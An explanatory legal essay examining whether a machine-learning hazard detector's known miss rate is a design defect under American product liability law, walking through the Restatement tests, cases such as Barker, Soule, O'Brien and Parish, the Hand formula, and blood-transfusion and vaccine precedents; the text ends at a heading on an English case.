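# When a Known Error Rate in an AI Component Counts as a Design Defect

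## The legal tests for a defective design and the meaning of an error rate

Product liability law makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the injuries that the defect causes. In the United States it is mostly state law made by judges. Almost everything in it depends on the meaning of "defect", because a maker is not liable merely for having made the product that hurt someone. Machine-learning components are hard to fit into this law. A vision model that spots pedestrians, or a classifier that flags weapons in camera footage, learns its behavior from examples and gets some cases wrong. Its maker usually knows the error rate before the first sale, having measured it to decide whether the component was ready.

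Suppose a company sells a hazard detector knowing from its own tests that it misses one hazard in 10,000, and someone is hurt when it misses one. To decide whether the detector is defective, a court would need to know, besides the error rate, what the 10,000 refers to, which legal test applies, and whether the company could have caught the missed hazard some other way at a tolerable cost.

### Three kinds of defect

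American courts generally sort product defects into the three kinds defined in the 1998 product liability volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and its restatements set out the law in the form of a code but bind nobody until a court adopts them. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, reprints the definitions. A manufacturing defect exists when one unit departs from the product's intended design, and the seller is liable for it however careful the production was. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, shared by every unit, that makes the product not reasonably safe. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced the risk.

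*Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (California Supreme Court, 1978) gives examples of a manufacturing defect (the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes without explanation), a design defect (an earthmover built without rear-view mirrors), and a warning defect (a telescope sold with poor instructions for fitting its sun filter).

The bottle and the detector have the same failure rate but belong in different categories. One bottle in 10,000 explodes because it was made wrong, and the other 9,999 are sound. The detector misses one hazard in 10,000, and because every unit runs the same trained model, every unit would miss that hazard under the same conditions. The company shipped the model knowing this. The miss rate is therefore a matter of design, whereas a cracked lens on a single unit would be a manufacturing defect.

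The reasoning in *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, a 2007 Texas Supreme Court decision reprinted in the CALI chapter, supports that classification, although a claimant might cite the case to argue for a manufacturing defect, which is much easier to win on. A nearly new pickup truck lost its rear axle, and the driver won at trial. The court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck deviated "from its specifications or planned output". A claimant could argue that a detector's planned output is a detection, so every miss is a deviation. But a company that measured the miss rate and accepted it has made the misses part of its plan. The court required deviation in order to keep manufacturing claims separate from design claims, and it added that in Texas a malfunction alone is not generally enough to prove a defect. Some other courts do let a jury infer a defect from the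 way a product failed, a rule called the malfunction doctrine.

Printing the error rate on the box would help the company against a warning claim, but much less against a design claim, at least in California. The California Supreme Court had already held that a jury could find a power mower with an unguarded hole defective even though anyone could see the hole. In *Barker*, the court repeated its reason, which was that the public's low opinion of a dangerous product should not reduce the maker's responsibility for it. On that view, the standard for software does not drop because the public has grown used to unreliable software.

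These tests apply only to products. The Restatement's rule covers those who sell or distribute "products", and a company that supplies software over a network can argue that it provides a service. If a court agrees, the injured person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company behaved unreasonably, and cannot rely on rules that concern only the thing sold. Courts have begun to reach different answers, and one has treated a chatbot app as a product. Component makers also had an argument under the older Restatement. Its text in LSU's *Products Liability* includes a caveat in which the Institute declined to say whether strict liability reaches the seller of a part that someone else assembles into a larger product.

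### What the ordinary consumer expects

That older text is section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the Institute endorsed in 1965 and most states then adopted. It makes a commercial seller liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". In a comment, the drafters defined "unreasonably dangerous" as more dangerous than the ordinary consumer, with the knowledge common to the community, would contemplate. This definition is the source of the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

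The consumer expectations test has lost ground. The American Law Institute describes its 1998 volume as superseding section 402A, and Clune (2024) reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half the states have dropped or restricted the test. Critics call it vague, and error rates illustrate their objection. People who buy a detector don't have a precise error rate in mind. One juror may think that any miss is a failure, while another may think that everybody knows devices fail occasionally. The test gives them no common scale for deciding whether an error rate of one in 10,000 is too high.

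### Risk against utility

Section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement replaces the test of consumer expectations with a comparison between the product's design and an alternative. A design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving that alternative out "renders the product not reasonably safe". This is the most demanding version of the risk-utility test, which finds a design defective when its risks outweigh its benefits. A model jury charge from the New Jersey Courts quotes a draft comment under which the claimant must show that an alternative was technologically feasible and practical, and would have reduced or prevented the harm. According to the CALI chapter, many lawyers have objected to this burden because it appears to turn one useful kind of evidence into a requirement.

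The jury weighs the risks and benefits of leaving out a particular feature, rather than those of the whole product. A second part of the New Jersey charge quotes the scholar David Owen, whom the Restatement's commentary also quotes, as saying that the jury must decide whether the maker's failure to adopt the feature the claimant proposes was, on balance, right or wrong. Owen called this micro-balancing. For the detector, it means that the company cannot win just by showing that detectors save many lives, because the dispute is about the second sensor or extra software check that the company left off. The New Jersey Courts also tell jurors in a footnote that a better proposal does not automatically win the case, which fits the Restatement's further condition that the product without the feature be not reasonably safe.

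### How California combines the tests

Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground in 1970 when the load seemed to tip. His co-workers shouted at him to jump, and when he did, falling lumber struck him. His expert said that outriggers, the arms that steady a crane, would probably have prevented the accident. The defense replied that no competing loader of similar height had them, though one competitor offered them as an option on a taller machine. The jury sided with the defendants by ten votes to two. The California Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had told jurors to look for a design "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and it explained what jurors should look for instead.

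A claimant in California can win by showing that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its inherent danger. California courts call this second route the risk-benefit test. Under it, a jury may weigh the gravity and likelihood of the danger, whether a safer alternative was mechanically feasible, and that alternative's cost and drawbacks. Passing one test is not a defense under the other. According to the state's standard instruction, published by Justia as *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a product can fail the consumer's expectations even though its benefits outweigh its risks.

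The shift in the burden of proof matters a great deal for a machine-learning component. The court put the burden on the maker because feasibility and cost are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". The gap between what the maker knows and what the injured person knows is probably wider with a trained model than it was with a loader. The maker has the test results, the records of rejected versions and the reasons for its settings, while the injured person has only seen the product fail once.

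*Barker* left open when a jury may rely on consumer expectations alone. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited this to cases where everyday experience is enough to show that a design fell below minimum safety. Its examples were cars that explode while idling at stoplights, lose their brakes on leaving the dealership, or catch fire after rolling over in a two-mile-per-hour collision. Terri Soule's Camaro had collided with a skidding car. A front wheel broke loose, and the floor crumpled into her feet and broke both ankles. General Motors argued that ordinary drivers do not know how a wheel bracket should behave in such a crash, and that courts should abolish the consumer expectations test. The court agreed about the bracket but kept the test. It let Soule keep her $1.65 million because the mistaken jury instruction on consumer expectations had not affected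 the verdict.

In such a case the maker may not use expert evidence about the design's relative risks and benefits as a defense. A detector company sued under this test could not defend itself by proving that 9,999 successes in 10,000 is an excellent record, or that no rival does better. The jury considers how the product failed on one occasion, and the error rate has little bearing on its decision.

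Whether the consumer expectations test applies to a missed hazard depends a good deal on whether the hazard is more like an airbag that fails to open or a drug's rare side effect. *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002) is encouraging for claimants. McCabe had bought a car with an airbag for safety and expected it to open in a high-speed head-on collision, but it did not. Honda argued that the airbag had performed as designed and that the technology was too sophisticated for lay expectations, but the appeal court refused to rule out the test. In drug cases, however, California courts have refused to apply it to a rare side effect, reasoning that consumers know little about how drugs work or how to judge their safety. A rare side effect is also, in a sense, a known error rate, because the maker knows what small share of uses goes wrong.

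The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) reviews both lines of cases and leans toward caution. A two-year-old climbed into a Model X through an open door, with the key fob inside, and drove it into his mother. She relied on consumer expectations alone and lost. The court accepted that Americans may well expect toddlers to be unable to start cars. But it reasoned that nearly every injury from a product is unexpected, and if surprise were enough, every product would have a design defect. The same reasoning applies to a claimant who says only "I did not expect the detector to miss". A claimant has a better chance if the miss was crude, such as missing a pedestrian directly ahead in daylight, than if it took an unusual combination of glare, angle and speed.

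### What an error rate counts

A detector can fail to report a real hazard (a false negative, or miss) or report a hazard that is not there (a false positive). Most detectors internally compute a score, and the designer picks the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more real hazards but also raises more false alarms, so the miss rate is partly the designer's choice.

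Rates also depend on what one divides by. Say the company has 100,000 detectors in service, each used 1,000 times a year, and a real hazard turns up in one use out of 100. That makes 100 million uses and a million hazards a year. Missing one hazard in 10,000 then comes to:

- one miss per million uses;
- one miss per thousand years for any single detector;
- 100 misses a year across all the detectors, about two a week.

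The thousand years and the two a week describe the same fact. A company's lawyer will prefer the first figure and a claimant's lawyer the second, and a jury that hears only one learns little about the risk.

Suppose the detector also raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 uses without a hazard, or 99,000 a year. The designer could lower the threshold so that misses fall by half, to 50 a year, while false alarms rise tenfold, to 990,000. If an alarm only makes a noise, the new setting may be safer, although people stop heeding a device that is wrong half the time it sounds. If the alarm makes a vehicle brake hard, the new setting could easily hurt more people than it saves. If one miss in five injures someone, the change prevents ten injuries a year but adds 891,000 false alarms. The gain disappears if just one in 89,100 of those extra alarms causes a comparable injury.

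The *Barker* court discussed a mechanical version of this problem, an earlier case about the position of a car's fuel tank. Moving the tank might have prevented the explosion in that case but created a greater risk in more common accidents. A claimant who argues that the threshold should have been lower faces the same objection, because changing the threshold trades one error for the other using the same information. A claimant can avoid the objection by proposing a cross-check, meaning a second sensor, model, rule or person that tests an output before it takes effect. A good cross-check adds information, so it may reduce both errors.

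An average error rate also may not show where the errors fall. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that the type of mistake a model makes matters as well as the number, and asks whether a human could understand the mistake and work around it. If a system misses one case in 10,000, those misses could be scattered at random or concentrated on children at dusk. Concentrated errors are worse for the children and harder to defend in court, because the designer knows where to look and can fix them more easily.

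### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to put such weighing into symbols comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a negligence case about a barge that broke loose and sank while the man supposed to be watching it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things. In the algebra that Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* reproduces, P is the probability of the accident, L the injury if it happens and B the burden of adequate precautions, and a person who omits the precaution is negligent if

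B < PL

The factors in *Barker* almost all correspond to terms in Hand's formula, even though the formula concerns conduct and product liability is supposed to concern products. The likelihood of harm is P, its gravity is L, and the cost and drawbacks of the alternative design make up B. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* describes how design and warning claims have moved from strict liability toward something closer to negligence.

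It is tempting to put the error rate in for P. That is a mistake. P is the chance of an injury over whatever period B pays for, and the miss rate is only one of its ingredients. For one detector over one year, with the figures above:

P = 1,000 uses × 1/100 hazards per use × 1/10,000 misses per hazard × 1/5 injuries per miss = 1/5,000

If the average injury costs $100,000, PL is $20 per detector per year. A cross-check that catches half the misses would prevent $10 of that harm, so its burden, B, should be compared with $10. B includes the price of the hardware, any delay the cross-check causes, and any injuries from false alarms it adds.

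*Barker* still differs from the Hand formula in two ways. First, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Second, the court wrote that a manufacturer that took reasonable precautions may be cleared of negligence but still be strictly liable if the jury concludes with hindsight that the design was unsafe.

### Mitigation left out and mitigation that did not exist

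If the company whose detector missed had a feasible mitigation and left it out, the known error rate counts against it. The company could have added a second sensor of a different type, sent doubtful cases to a person, or programmed the system to abstain (decline to act) when its confidence was low. The rate proves that the risk was foreseeable and shows how much there was to gain from reducing it. The parties then argue at trial about the mitigation's cost and side effects, as they have in cases about loaders and fuel tanks.

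Even then, the claimant has to connect the omission to the injury. In *Soule*, the California Supreme Court accepted General Motors' proposition that a defect is not a legal cause of harm that would have happened without it. A cross-check that catches half of all misses might or might not have caught the one at issue. With some software, the parties can find out by running the recorded input through the proposed alternative. No comparable test was possible with Soule's Camaro, because a salvage dealer had thrown away the crumpled floor panel.

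In the other version, the company had already adopted every mitigation that was feasible when it sold the detector, and the detector still missed one hazard in 10,000. It is very hard to show that this residual error is a design defect under section 2(b), because the claimant must identify an alternative design and has none to offer. The consumer expectations test doesn't require an alternative, so where courts still use that test, failure to detect an obvious enough hazard could still count as a defect.

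California's risk-benefit test is less clear. The feasibility of an alternative design is one factor among several, and in *Soule* the court said that a maker need not prove its design the safest possible, only that the benefits outweigh the dangers. In theory, a design could therefore fail the test even if nobody could have improved it. Yet the *Barker* court also described the test's target as "excessive preventable danger", and an error that no one knew how to prevent is hard to describe as "preventable". *Verdict* (2006), a legal magazine, asks what happens under *Barker* if no better design existed, or could reasonably have been developed, when the maker built the product.

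## American cases in which no safer design was proved

In many American states, courts rarely have to decide whether a design can be defective even if nobody could have improved it. Someone hurt when the detector missed a hazard would first have to say what the company should have built instead and produce evidence that it would have worked.

### What a claimant has to prove

The alternative design must have been technically feasible and not impractically expensive when the maker sold the product. It must also have been likely to prevent or lessen the claimant's injury without adding dangers as great as those it removed. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, reviewed the case law state by state to see what courts require. The two law professors had drafted the 1998 Restatement, so they were partly assessing their own work, but their footnotes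 usefully list the ways claimants lose.

A federal court in Delaware ruled for IBM because the claimant had no evidence that a different keyboard would have prevented carpal tunnel syndrome. Another federal court, applying Virginia law, accepted that a guardrail and harness on a warehouse machine were probably affordable, but ruled for the maker because they did not suit the operators' work. A federal appeals court applying Texas law overturned a jury verdict against a ladder company because the claimant's expert had never evaluated the risks of the proposed change.

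In an Illinois case about a car seat, the issue was whether a different design would create new dangers. A drunk driver hit James Mikolajczyk's Ford Escort from behind at high speed, and the seat threw him backward and his head struck the rear seat. His widow said the seat was defective. Ford answered that a seat that yields protects people better over the whole range of collisions. In 2008 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a new trial so that a jury could weigh that argument. A seat that would have saved Mikolajczyk may well hurt more people in slower collisions, which are far more common.

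This condition is also the hardest to meet with a trained model. Replaying the recorded input through a second model may show that the second model would have caught the hazard that hurt the claimant. To learn how that model would perform in the other 100 million uses a year, the expert has to run it on a large, representative sample and count both the hazards it catches and the new false alarms.

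Under a comment to section 2(b), the claimant does not have to build a prototype and can rely on qualified expert testimony instead. Obvious cases need no expert. The comment's example is a stuffed toy whose hard plastic buttons come off and could choke a child. In practice, federal judges often want to see testing. Under the US Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, they exclude expert opinion that has no reliable basis, and Twerski and Henderson report that judges in New York have rejected untested designs for a child-proof cigarette lighter and a coffee maker on this ground. Software is usually cheaper to test than hardware if the company hands over the model and the recordings.

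A different product already on the market can serve as the alternative if it does the same or nearly the same job at lower risk and comparable cost. Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the job. New York's courts dismissed a claim that tobacco companies should have sold light cigarettes instead of regular ones. They reasoned that light cigarettes are no substitute for regular ones, and that holding the companies liable would mean treating all regular cigarettes as defective. A detector with radar and a camera is clearly the same kind of product as one with only a camera, but a human guard probably is not, even if the guard would miss fewer hazards.

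Component suppliers are more exposed to liability if they already sell a safer version to other customers. In *Buonanno v. Colmar Belting Co.* (1999), a worker lost his balance and his arm went into a conveyor. The Rhode Island Supreme Court let the claim against the pulley's maker go forward because the company had been making a better-guarded pulley for other customers. A plaintiff could use the same kind of evidence against a supplier that offers a vision model with a cross-check to some buyers and without one to others.

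### The pool liner in O'Brien

The best-known decision holding that a claimant need not prove a safer alternative design concerns a backyard swimming pool. In May 1974 Gary O'Brien, who was twenty-three, arrived uninvited at a house and dove into an above-ground pool holding about three and a half feet of water. His outstretched hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom, and his head struck it. A decal on the outside of the pool read "DO NOT DIVE" in half-inch letters.

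O'Brien's expert compared wet vinyl with rubber latex, a lining for in-ground pools, and testified that the vinyl was over twice as slippery. The trial judge stopped him from discussing whether latex would work in an above-ground pool, and the expert admitted that he knew of no above-ground pool lined with anything but vinyl. An expert for the manufacturer, Muskin, testified that vinyl was the best material available because a diver's arms glide along it, which keeps the head from hitting the bottom. The judge did not let the jury decide the design claim. On the warning claim, the jury found O'Brien 85 percent at fault, which barred him from recovering anything under state law.

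In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp* (1983), Pollock, writing for the majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court, held that the jury should also have considered the design of an above-ground pool. A jury might find that the pool's risks outweighed its utility even if there was no other way to make its bottom. Evidence about the state of the art (what was technically achievable at the time) was relevant but not decisive. Pollock also reasoned that an essential product that can be made in only one way deserves more tolerance than a recreational luxury.

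O'Brien won only a new trial, and although his case is known as one with no safer design, there was some evidence of one. One of Muskin's managers had testified that the embossing on the vinyl could have been deeper, which would presumably have made it less slippery. The court's statement about a product with no alternative was therefore broader than the evidence required.

On this reasoning, a maker can't defend a residual error just by proving that it couldn't be reduced. The jury would still consider what the product is for. It would probably accept a hazard detector that prevents many more injuries than it lets through, but it might not accept a novelty gadget with the same error rate.

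Justice Schreiber, who dissented in part, thought that a maker should be strictly liable only if something is wrong with its product, and that nothing is wrong with a design that has no known alternative and carries an adequate warning. He considered liability for such a design to be absolute liability. He could imagine imposing it for toy guns that fire hard rubber pellets at children, but he wanted judges to make that decision, because a jury's verdict on a class of product sets no precedent. Two juries could disagree about whether a miss rate of one in 10,000 is tolerable in the same detector. Pollock answered that Schreiber's rule would let manufacturers avoid liability by attaching a warning label, no matter how many people their products killed.

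### New Jersey's statute

The state legislature largely sided with Schreiber in 1987. Under New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Exemptions from liability* (2020), a maker is not liable for a design if, when the product left its control, there was no practical and technically feasible alternative that would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function.

New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), the model jury charge for these cases, calls this an absolute defense that ends the case. It also defeats a claim based on consumer expectations. Ohio has a similar provision. In these two states, a company that can prove its detector's misses could not have been reduced should win under either test, even if the miss looks crude to a layperson.

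But the company has the burden of proof. It would need to convince a jury that no second sensor, rule or human check would have worked, and its own records of rejected versions may contain evidence to the contrary. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), claimants in New Jersey can still plead either that a product's risks outweighed its utility or that a feasible alternative existed. Claimants can apparently still begin a lawsuit on O'Brien's theory, but it fails once the maker proves that there was no alternative.

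New Jersey Courts list three conditions for the statute's exception. The product must be egregiously unsafe or ultra-hazardous. Ordinary users must be unable to recognize its risks, or it must threaten serious injury to people other than the user. It must also have little or no usefulness. A detector that fails to protect bystanders might meet the second condition, but a company could easily show that a working hazard detector is useful.

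### A trampoline and the exploding cigar

Iowa's Supreme Court adopted section 2(b) in 2002. Four years later it decided the case of James Parish, who had tried a back somersault on his brother's fourteen-foot trampoline, landed on his head and lost the use of his arms and legs. Parish conceded that he could offer no better design. He argued that none existed, because nobody can use a trampoline safely in a backyard without training and supervision.

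Parish relied on comment e to section 2(b), which allows liability without proof of a safer alternative when a design is "manifestly unreasonable" because the product has low social utility and is highly dangerous. The Restatement's example is an exploding cigar that sets fire to a man's beard. No alternative design could deliver the same prank, but a court that recognized the exception could let a jury find the cigar defective because it should never have been on the market.

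In *Parish v. Icon Health & Fitness, Inc.* (2006), Larson, writing for the court, refused to treat a trampoline like comment e's exploding cigar and upheld summary judgment for the manufacturer, Jumpking. He noted that comment d requires an alternative design for common and widely distributed products, and lists alcoholic drinks, firearms and above-ground swimming pools, the product at issue in *O'Brien*. He also quoted Henderson telling an audience that products bad enough for comment e were rare and "probably non-existent". New Jersey's legislators had similarly extreme products in mind when they wrote their own exception, and gave as examples a deadly toy for young children and a product marketed for dangerous criminal activities.

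The decision is unusually close to the problem of a known error rate because the parties had injury rates. Parish's own evidence was that 2.1 percent of trampolines were associated with an injury in 2002 and that 0.5 percent of jumpers were hurt. If the second rate applies to the roughly 14 million users the court cited, about 70,000 people were hurt in a year. The court nevertheless counted the data in Jumpking's favor, noting that federal safety officials ranked trampolines twelfth among recreational products for injuries, behind basketball and bicycles. That ranking is hard to interpret without knowing how many people do each activity and for how long. The court weighed the injuries against the value of trampolines for exercise, entertainment, and therapy for children with cystic fibrosis.

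Without an alternative design, a substantial and well-documented injury rate was not enough to get Parish's case to a jury. A company with a new kind of AI product could not rely on comment d in quite the same way, because its product may be neither common nor widely distributed. It would still benefit from comment e, which requires low utility as well as high danger.

Twerski and Henderson write that they added comment e under pressure from critics, to "bear hug" the idea of condemning whole categories of products and so neutralize it. By their count, no court used the comment to condemn a product category in its first ten years. One judge, Guido Calabresi, argued in dissent in a 1997 federal appeal that category liability might fit Black Talon bullets, whose design exposed sharp claws on impact.

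### Where the states divide

In *Branham v. Ford Motor Co.* (2010), South Carolina's Supreme Court held that the risk-utility test, with proof of a feasible alternative design, was the only test for design claims in the state. A Ford Bronco II had rolled over and thrown out a young passenger, and a jury had awarded $31 million. Branham had met the test by pointing to a different suspension, but the court ordered a new trial because of other errors.

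A Texas statute requires the claimant to prove that a safer design would have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk without substantially impairing the product's utility. The design must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the seller's control, using knowledge that existed or was reasonably achievable. The wording resembles New Jersey's, but Texas puts the burden of proof on the claimant. If neither side can show whether a cross-check would have been feasible, the detector company wins in Texas but should lose on that defense in New Jersey.

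In *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool Co* (1997), shipyard workers sued over vibrating tools that had damaged their hands. Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected the requirement, in a draft of section 2(b), that claimants prove a safer alternative design. It objected that this would force claimants to hire experts even where a jury could infer a defect from the circumstances, and that some products may be unreasonably dangerous though no alternative exists. For complex products, however, the court told juries to weigh risks and benefits. Justice Berdon, concurring, complained that this came "dangerously close" to the requirement the court had just rejected. The workers had in fact proved several alternatives. Twerski and Henderson, who had reason to dislike the decision, found no reported Connecticut case in which a claimant reached a jury without an alternative design, apart from cases of plain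 malfunction.

The disagreement decided the outcome of a Florida case, *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corp* (2015). William Aubin developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around internal organs, after working around building compounds that contained Union Carbide's asbestos. An appeals court applied section 2(b), which requires proof of a reasonable alternative design, and set aside the verdict in his favor. The Florida Supreme Court rejected that approach and kept the consumer expectations test, reasoning that requiring such proof would make strict liability harder to establish than negligence. Either side in Florida may still offer evidence about alternative designs.

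The number of states that require proof of a safer alternative design is disputed. Twerski and Henderson counted twenty-five, five of them by statute. Their count includes Rhode Island, whose Supreme Court had not ruled on the point; Virginia, where the classification rests on predictions by federal judges; and Minnesota, whose court had said that an alternative is not necessary in every case. The *Potter* court had done its own review and found that most states imposed no absolute requirement. Frank Vandall, a law professor, reached the same conclusion in 1995. Keating, in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, adds that Nevada's Supreme Court looked at the question in 2017 and named only eight states that use risk-utility as their sole test.

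These counts can differ so much because they use different criteria. A state may stay off Nevada's list because it allows claims based on consumer expectations, yet still require an alternative design from anyone who argues risk and utility. Twerski and Henderson also emphasize what happens in practice. Missouri's Supreme Court has rejected jury instructions based on the consumer expectations test, risk-utility balancing or the Restatement's requirement, but claimants there often lose before trial when the judge excludes their expert on the alternative design.

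That evidence about practice is limited, because most winning claimants would present an alternative design whether or not the law required one. A lawyer who has a good alternative will always present it, since jurors want to know what the maker should have done, and lawyers tend to decline cases in which they have none.

### Not selling the product

If no safer version of a product is possible, a claimant might argue that the maker should not have sold it. Parish made essentially this argument, and it failed. The argument had more success in New Hampshire, where the state Supreme Court had held in 2001 that a claimant need not prove a safer alternative.

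Karen Bartlett took sulindac, a generic painkiller, for a sore shoulder and suffered a rare reaction that destroyed more than half of her skin. Nobody could propose a safer design because sulindac is a single molecule and federal law requires a generic manufacturer to copy the approved version. A jury still found the drug defective and awarded her about $21 million. A federal appeals court upheld the award, reasoning that the manufacturer, Mutual Pharmaceutical, could have avoided the conflict between state and federal law by not selling the drug.

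In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co v. Bartlett* (2013), the US Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision by five votes to four. Federal law barred Mutual from changing either the drug or its label. The majority held that the company's option to leave the market did not remove the conflict between its state and federal duties, because if it did, such duties would almost never conflict.

The case was about pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. The Court did not decide whether withdrawal can count as an alternative design where federal law leaves the maker free to change its product. A company that sells hazard detectors can ordinarily retrain them or add a sensor, so *Bartlett* would give it little protection. (Courts also have separate rules for drugs and other medical products that are unavoidably unsafe.)

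A claimant may do better by proposing a partial withdrawal. Suppose the detector's misses cluster at dusk and no cross-check would catch them. The company could have sold the same detector with a setting that shuts it off at dusk and tells the user so. This is easier to present as an alternative design because the product stays on sale. The company would reply that a hazard detector that stops working every evening has lost much of its function, and that users are worse off with no detector than with an imperfect one. To answer the second point, the claimant would need evidence that people take more care when they know the detector is off.

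### The argument over the requirement

Twerski and Henderson argue that the requirement to prove a safer design follows logically from the risk-utility test. Under that test, they say, a design can be defective only because the maker should have made it more safely or because nobody should have sold that category of product. They say that American courts have never accepted the second kind of claim, because decisions such as whether to ban alcohol belong to a legislature. The first kind depends on a safer alternative, so in their view a court that treats the alternative as just one factor among several has misunderstood the test.

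"Never" is too strong, although the logic is good. *O'Brien* made such a claim possible, and Restatement commentary quoted by Larson describes several judicial attempts that higher authority overturned or legislatures curtailed. The jury in *Bartlett* found a drug defective even though nobody could redesign it. Twerski and Henderson's footnotes include other exceptions. In a 1998 case from Puerto Rico, a Toyota airbag burned a woman's face, and defense experts testified that no reasonable alternative was feasible. A federal appeals court upheld her verdict because the burden of justifying the design had shifted to Toyota and the jury did not have to believe the experts.

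Keating reads section 402A of the older Restatement as a system of enterprise liability, in which a business pays for the characteristic risks of its activity, whether or not it could reasonably have prevented them, and spreads the cost among those who benefit. He objects that the 1998 volume adopts negligence instead, though it is presented as only a summary of the cases. One of his examples is a sport utility vehicle that rolls over on a paved road. Its high, narrow build is justified because it lets the vehicle go off-road, but drivers may fairly expect it to stay upright on pavement. Under the consumer expectations test, its maker can be liable even if the design was, on balance, the right one.

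A measured error rate closely resembles a characteristic risk. In the detector example, the expected harm was $20 per detector per year. If no cross-check is feasible, section 2(b) leaves that cost with the people harmed when detectors fail, about twenty a year, who lose $100,000 each. Under enterprise liability, the company would pay the $2 million a year and could recover it by adding $20 a year to the price of each of its 100,000 detectors.

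Twerski and Henderson think that full enterprise liability would be unworkable. Without the requirement of a defect, they say, courts could not sort one cause of an accident from another, and insurers would face users who had too little reason to be careful. The worry about careless users is weaker when the victim is a bystander who never chose or operated the detector. The problem of sorting causes is harder to dismiss. If a detector misses a pedestrian whom the driver also failed to see, someone has to decide how much of the accident to attribute to the detector. Keating concedes that separating a maker's activity from a user's is difficult in design cases, and he does not hold makers responsible for the normal and desirable features of a product, such as the sharpness of a knife. A miss is not a desirable feature, so his view supports liability for a detector's misses more than for a knife's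 sharpness.

Both sides accept that a claimant needs no alternative design when a product plainly malfunctions. Section 3 of the 1998 Restatement contains a version of the malfunction doctrine, and its example is a new aircraft whose wings fall off in normal flight. Twerski and Henderson describe such products as failing in their manifestly intended function. A claimant could say the same of any hazard detector that misses a hazard. The company would answer that a detector working exactly as designed has one miss in 10,000, so a miss by itself is poor evidence that anything was wrong. That answer is weaker if the detector missed something it almost always caught in its own tests.

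## Infected blood and failing implants

In the 1960s, American doctors knew that some donated blood carried serum hepatitis, a viral infection of the liver, but they had no test for the virus. A blood bank could expect some of its bottles to make patients ill but could not tell which ones. A company that sells a hazard detector is in much the same position, because it knows roughly how many hazards its product will miss but not which ones. Courts have since faced the same problem with hip replacements and pacemakers, and European judges in particular have had to decide how much failure people must accept.

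### Hepatitis that no test could find

Frances Cunningham received blood transfusions at MacNeal Memorial Hospital in Berwyn, Illinois, in May 1960 and caught serum hepatitis. She sued the hospital for $50,000 under strict liability. Until then, American courts had rejected claims like hers, according to *Liability for Serum Hepatitis in Blood Transfusions*, a law review article. Many had reasoned that a hospital provides treatment and does not sell blood. MacNeal made the same argument, and added that blood is not a product and that nobody could have detected the virus.

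In 1970 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected all of this in *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital*. It held that blood was a product, like raw, unpackaged mushrooms, and that the hospital was in the business of selling it, just as a theater owner who sells popcorn is in the business of selling food. Whether the hospital could have found the virus was "of absolutely no moment". The court pointed out that nobody can find bad meat in a sealed can without opening it, or typhoid in a clam without a microscope, and that courts had still held sellers of such food liable. Bad cans and clams are rare among sound ones, so the court was in effect treating the infection as a manufacturing defect, though it did not use the term.

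The hospital also relied on comment k to section 402A of the older Restatement, which covers "unavoidably unsafe products". Under comment k, such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and supplies proper directions and warnings. The drafters' main example was the rabies vaccine of their day, which often did serious harm but was still right to use because the disease is so dreadful. The Illinois court confined the comment to products that, like the vaccine, are dangerous even when pure. It did not cover Cunningham's case because a contaminant in the blood had injured her.

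Oldham (1972), in *Strict Product Liability*, thought the Cunningham decision was sound only if the hospital could still avoid liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care in choosing healthy donors. The court had largely ruled out that defense, although it decided only that Cunningham's allegations, if true, were enough to support a claim, and sent the case back for trial.

A detector's miss is more like a vaccine's side effect than a virus in a bottle of blood, because every copy of the detector runs the same model. In principle, the company could therefore invoke comment k. But the drafters had mainly drugs in mind, and the comment protects only products that are "quite incapable of being made safe" for their ordinary use, so proof of a feasible cross-check would probably defeat the defense.

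Legislatures settled the question for blood. About twenty-five states already had statutes contrary to the Illinois decision when it was issued. Time's *Medicine* column described the alarm in hospitals and reported that more than 20,000 Americans had caught serum hepatitis in five years, many from transfusions. Illinois soon passed its own statute, which the Illinois Appellate Court later attributed in part to Cunningham's case. When Michael Hill sued over a transfusion he had received in June 1972, the trial judge dismissed his strict liability claim under the new law. Such statutes generally treat supplying blood as a service, so a patient has to prove negligence.

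Congress did something similar for childhood vaccines in 1986, when it set up a no-fault compensation program and restricted lawsuits against manufacturers. The restriction borrows from comment k and refers to side effects that were "unavoidable". In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the parents of a girl who had seizures after a vaccination argued that her injuries were avoidable because the company could have sold a safer vaccine. The US Supreme Court held that the statute bars all such design claims, whether or not a safer vaccine was possible.

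### An English judge excludes avoidability

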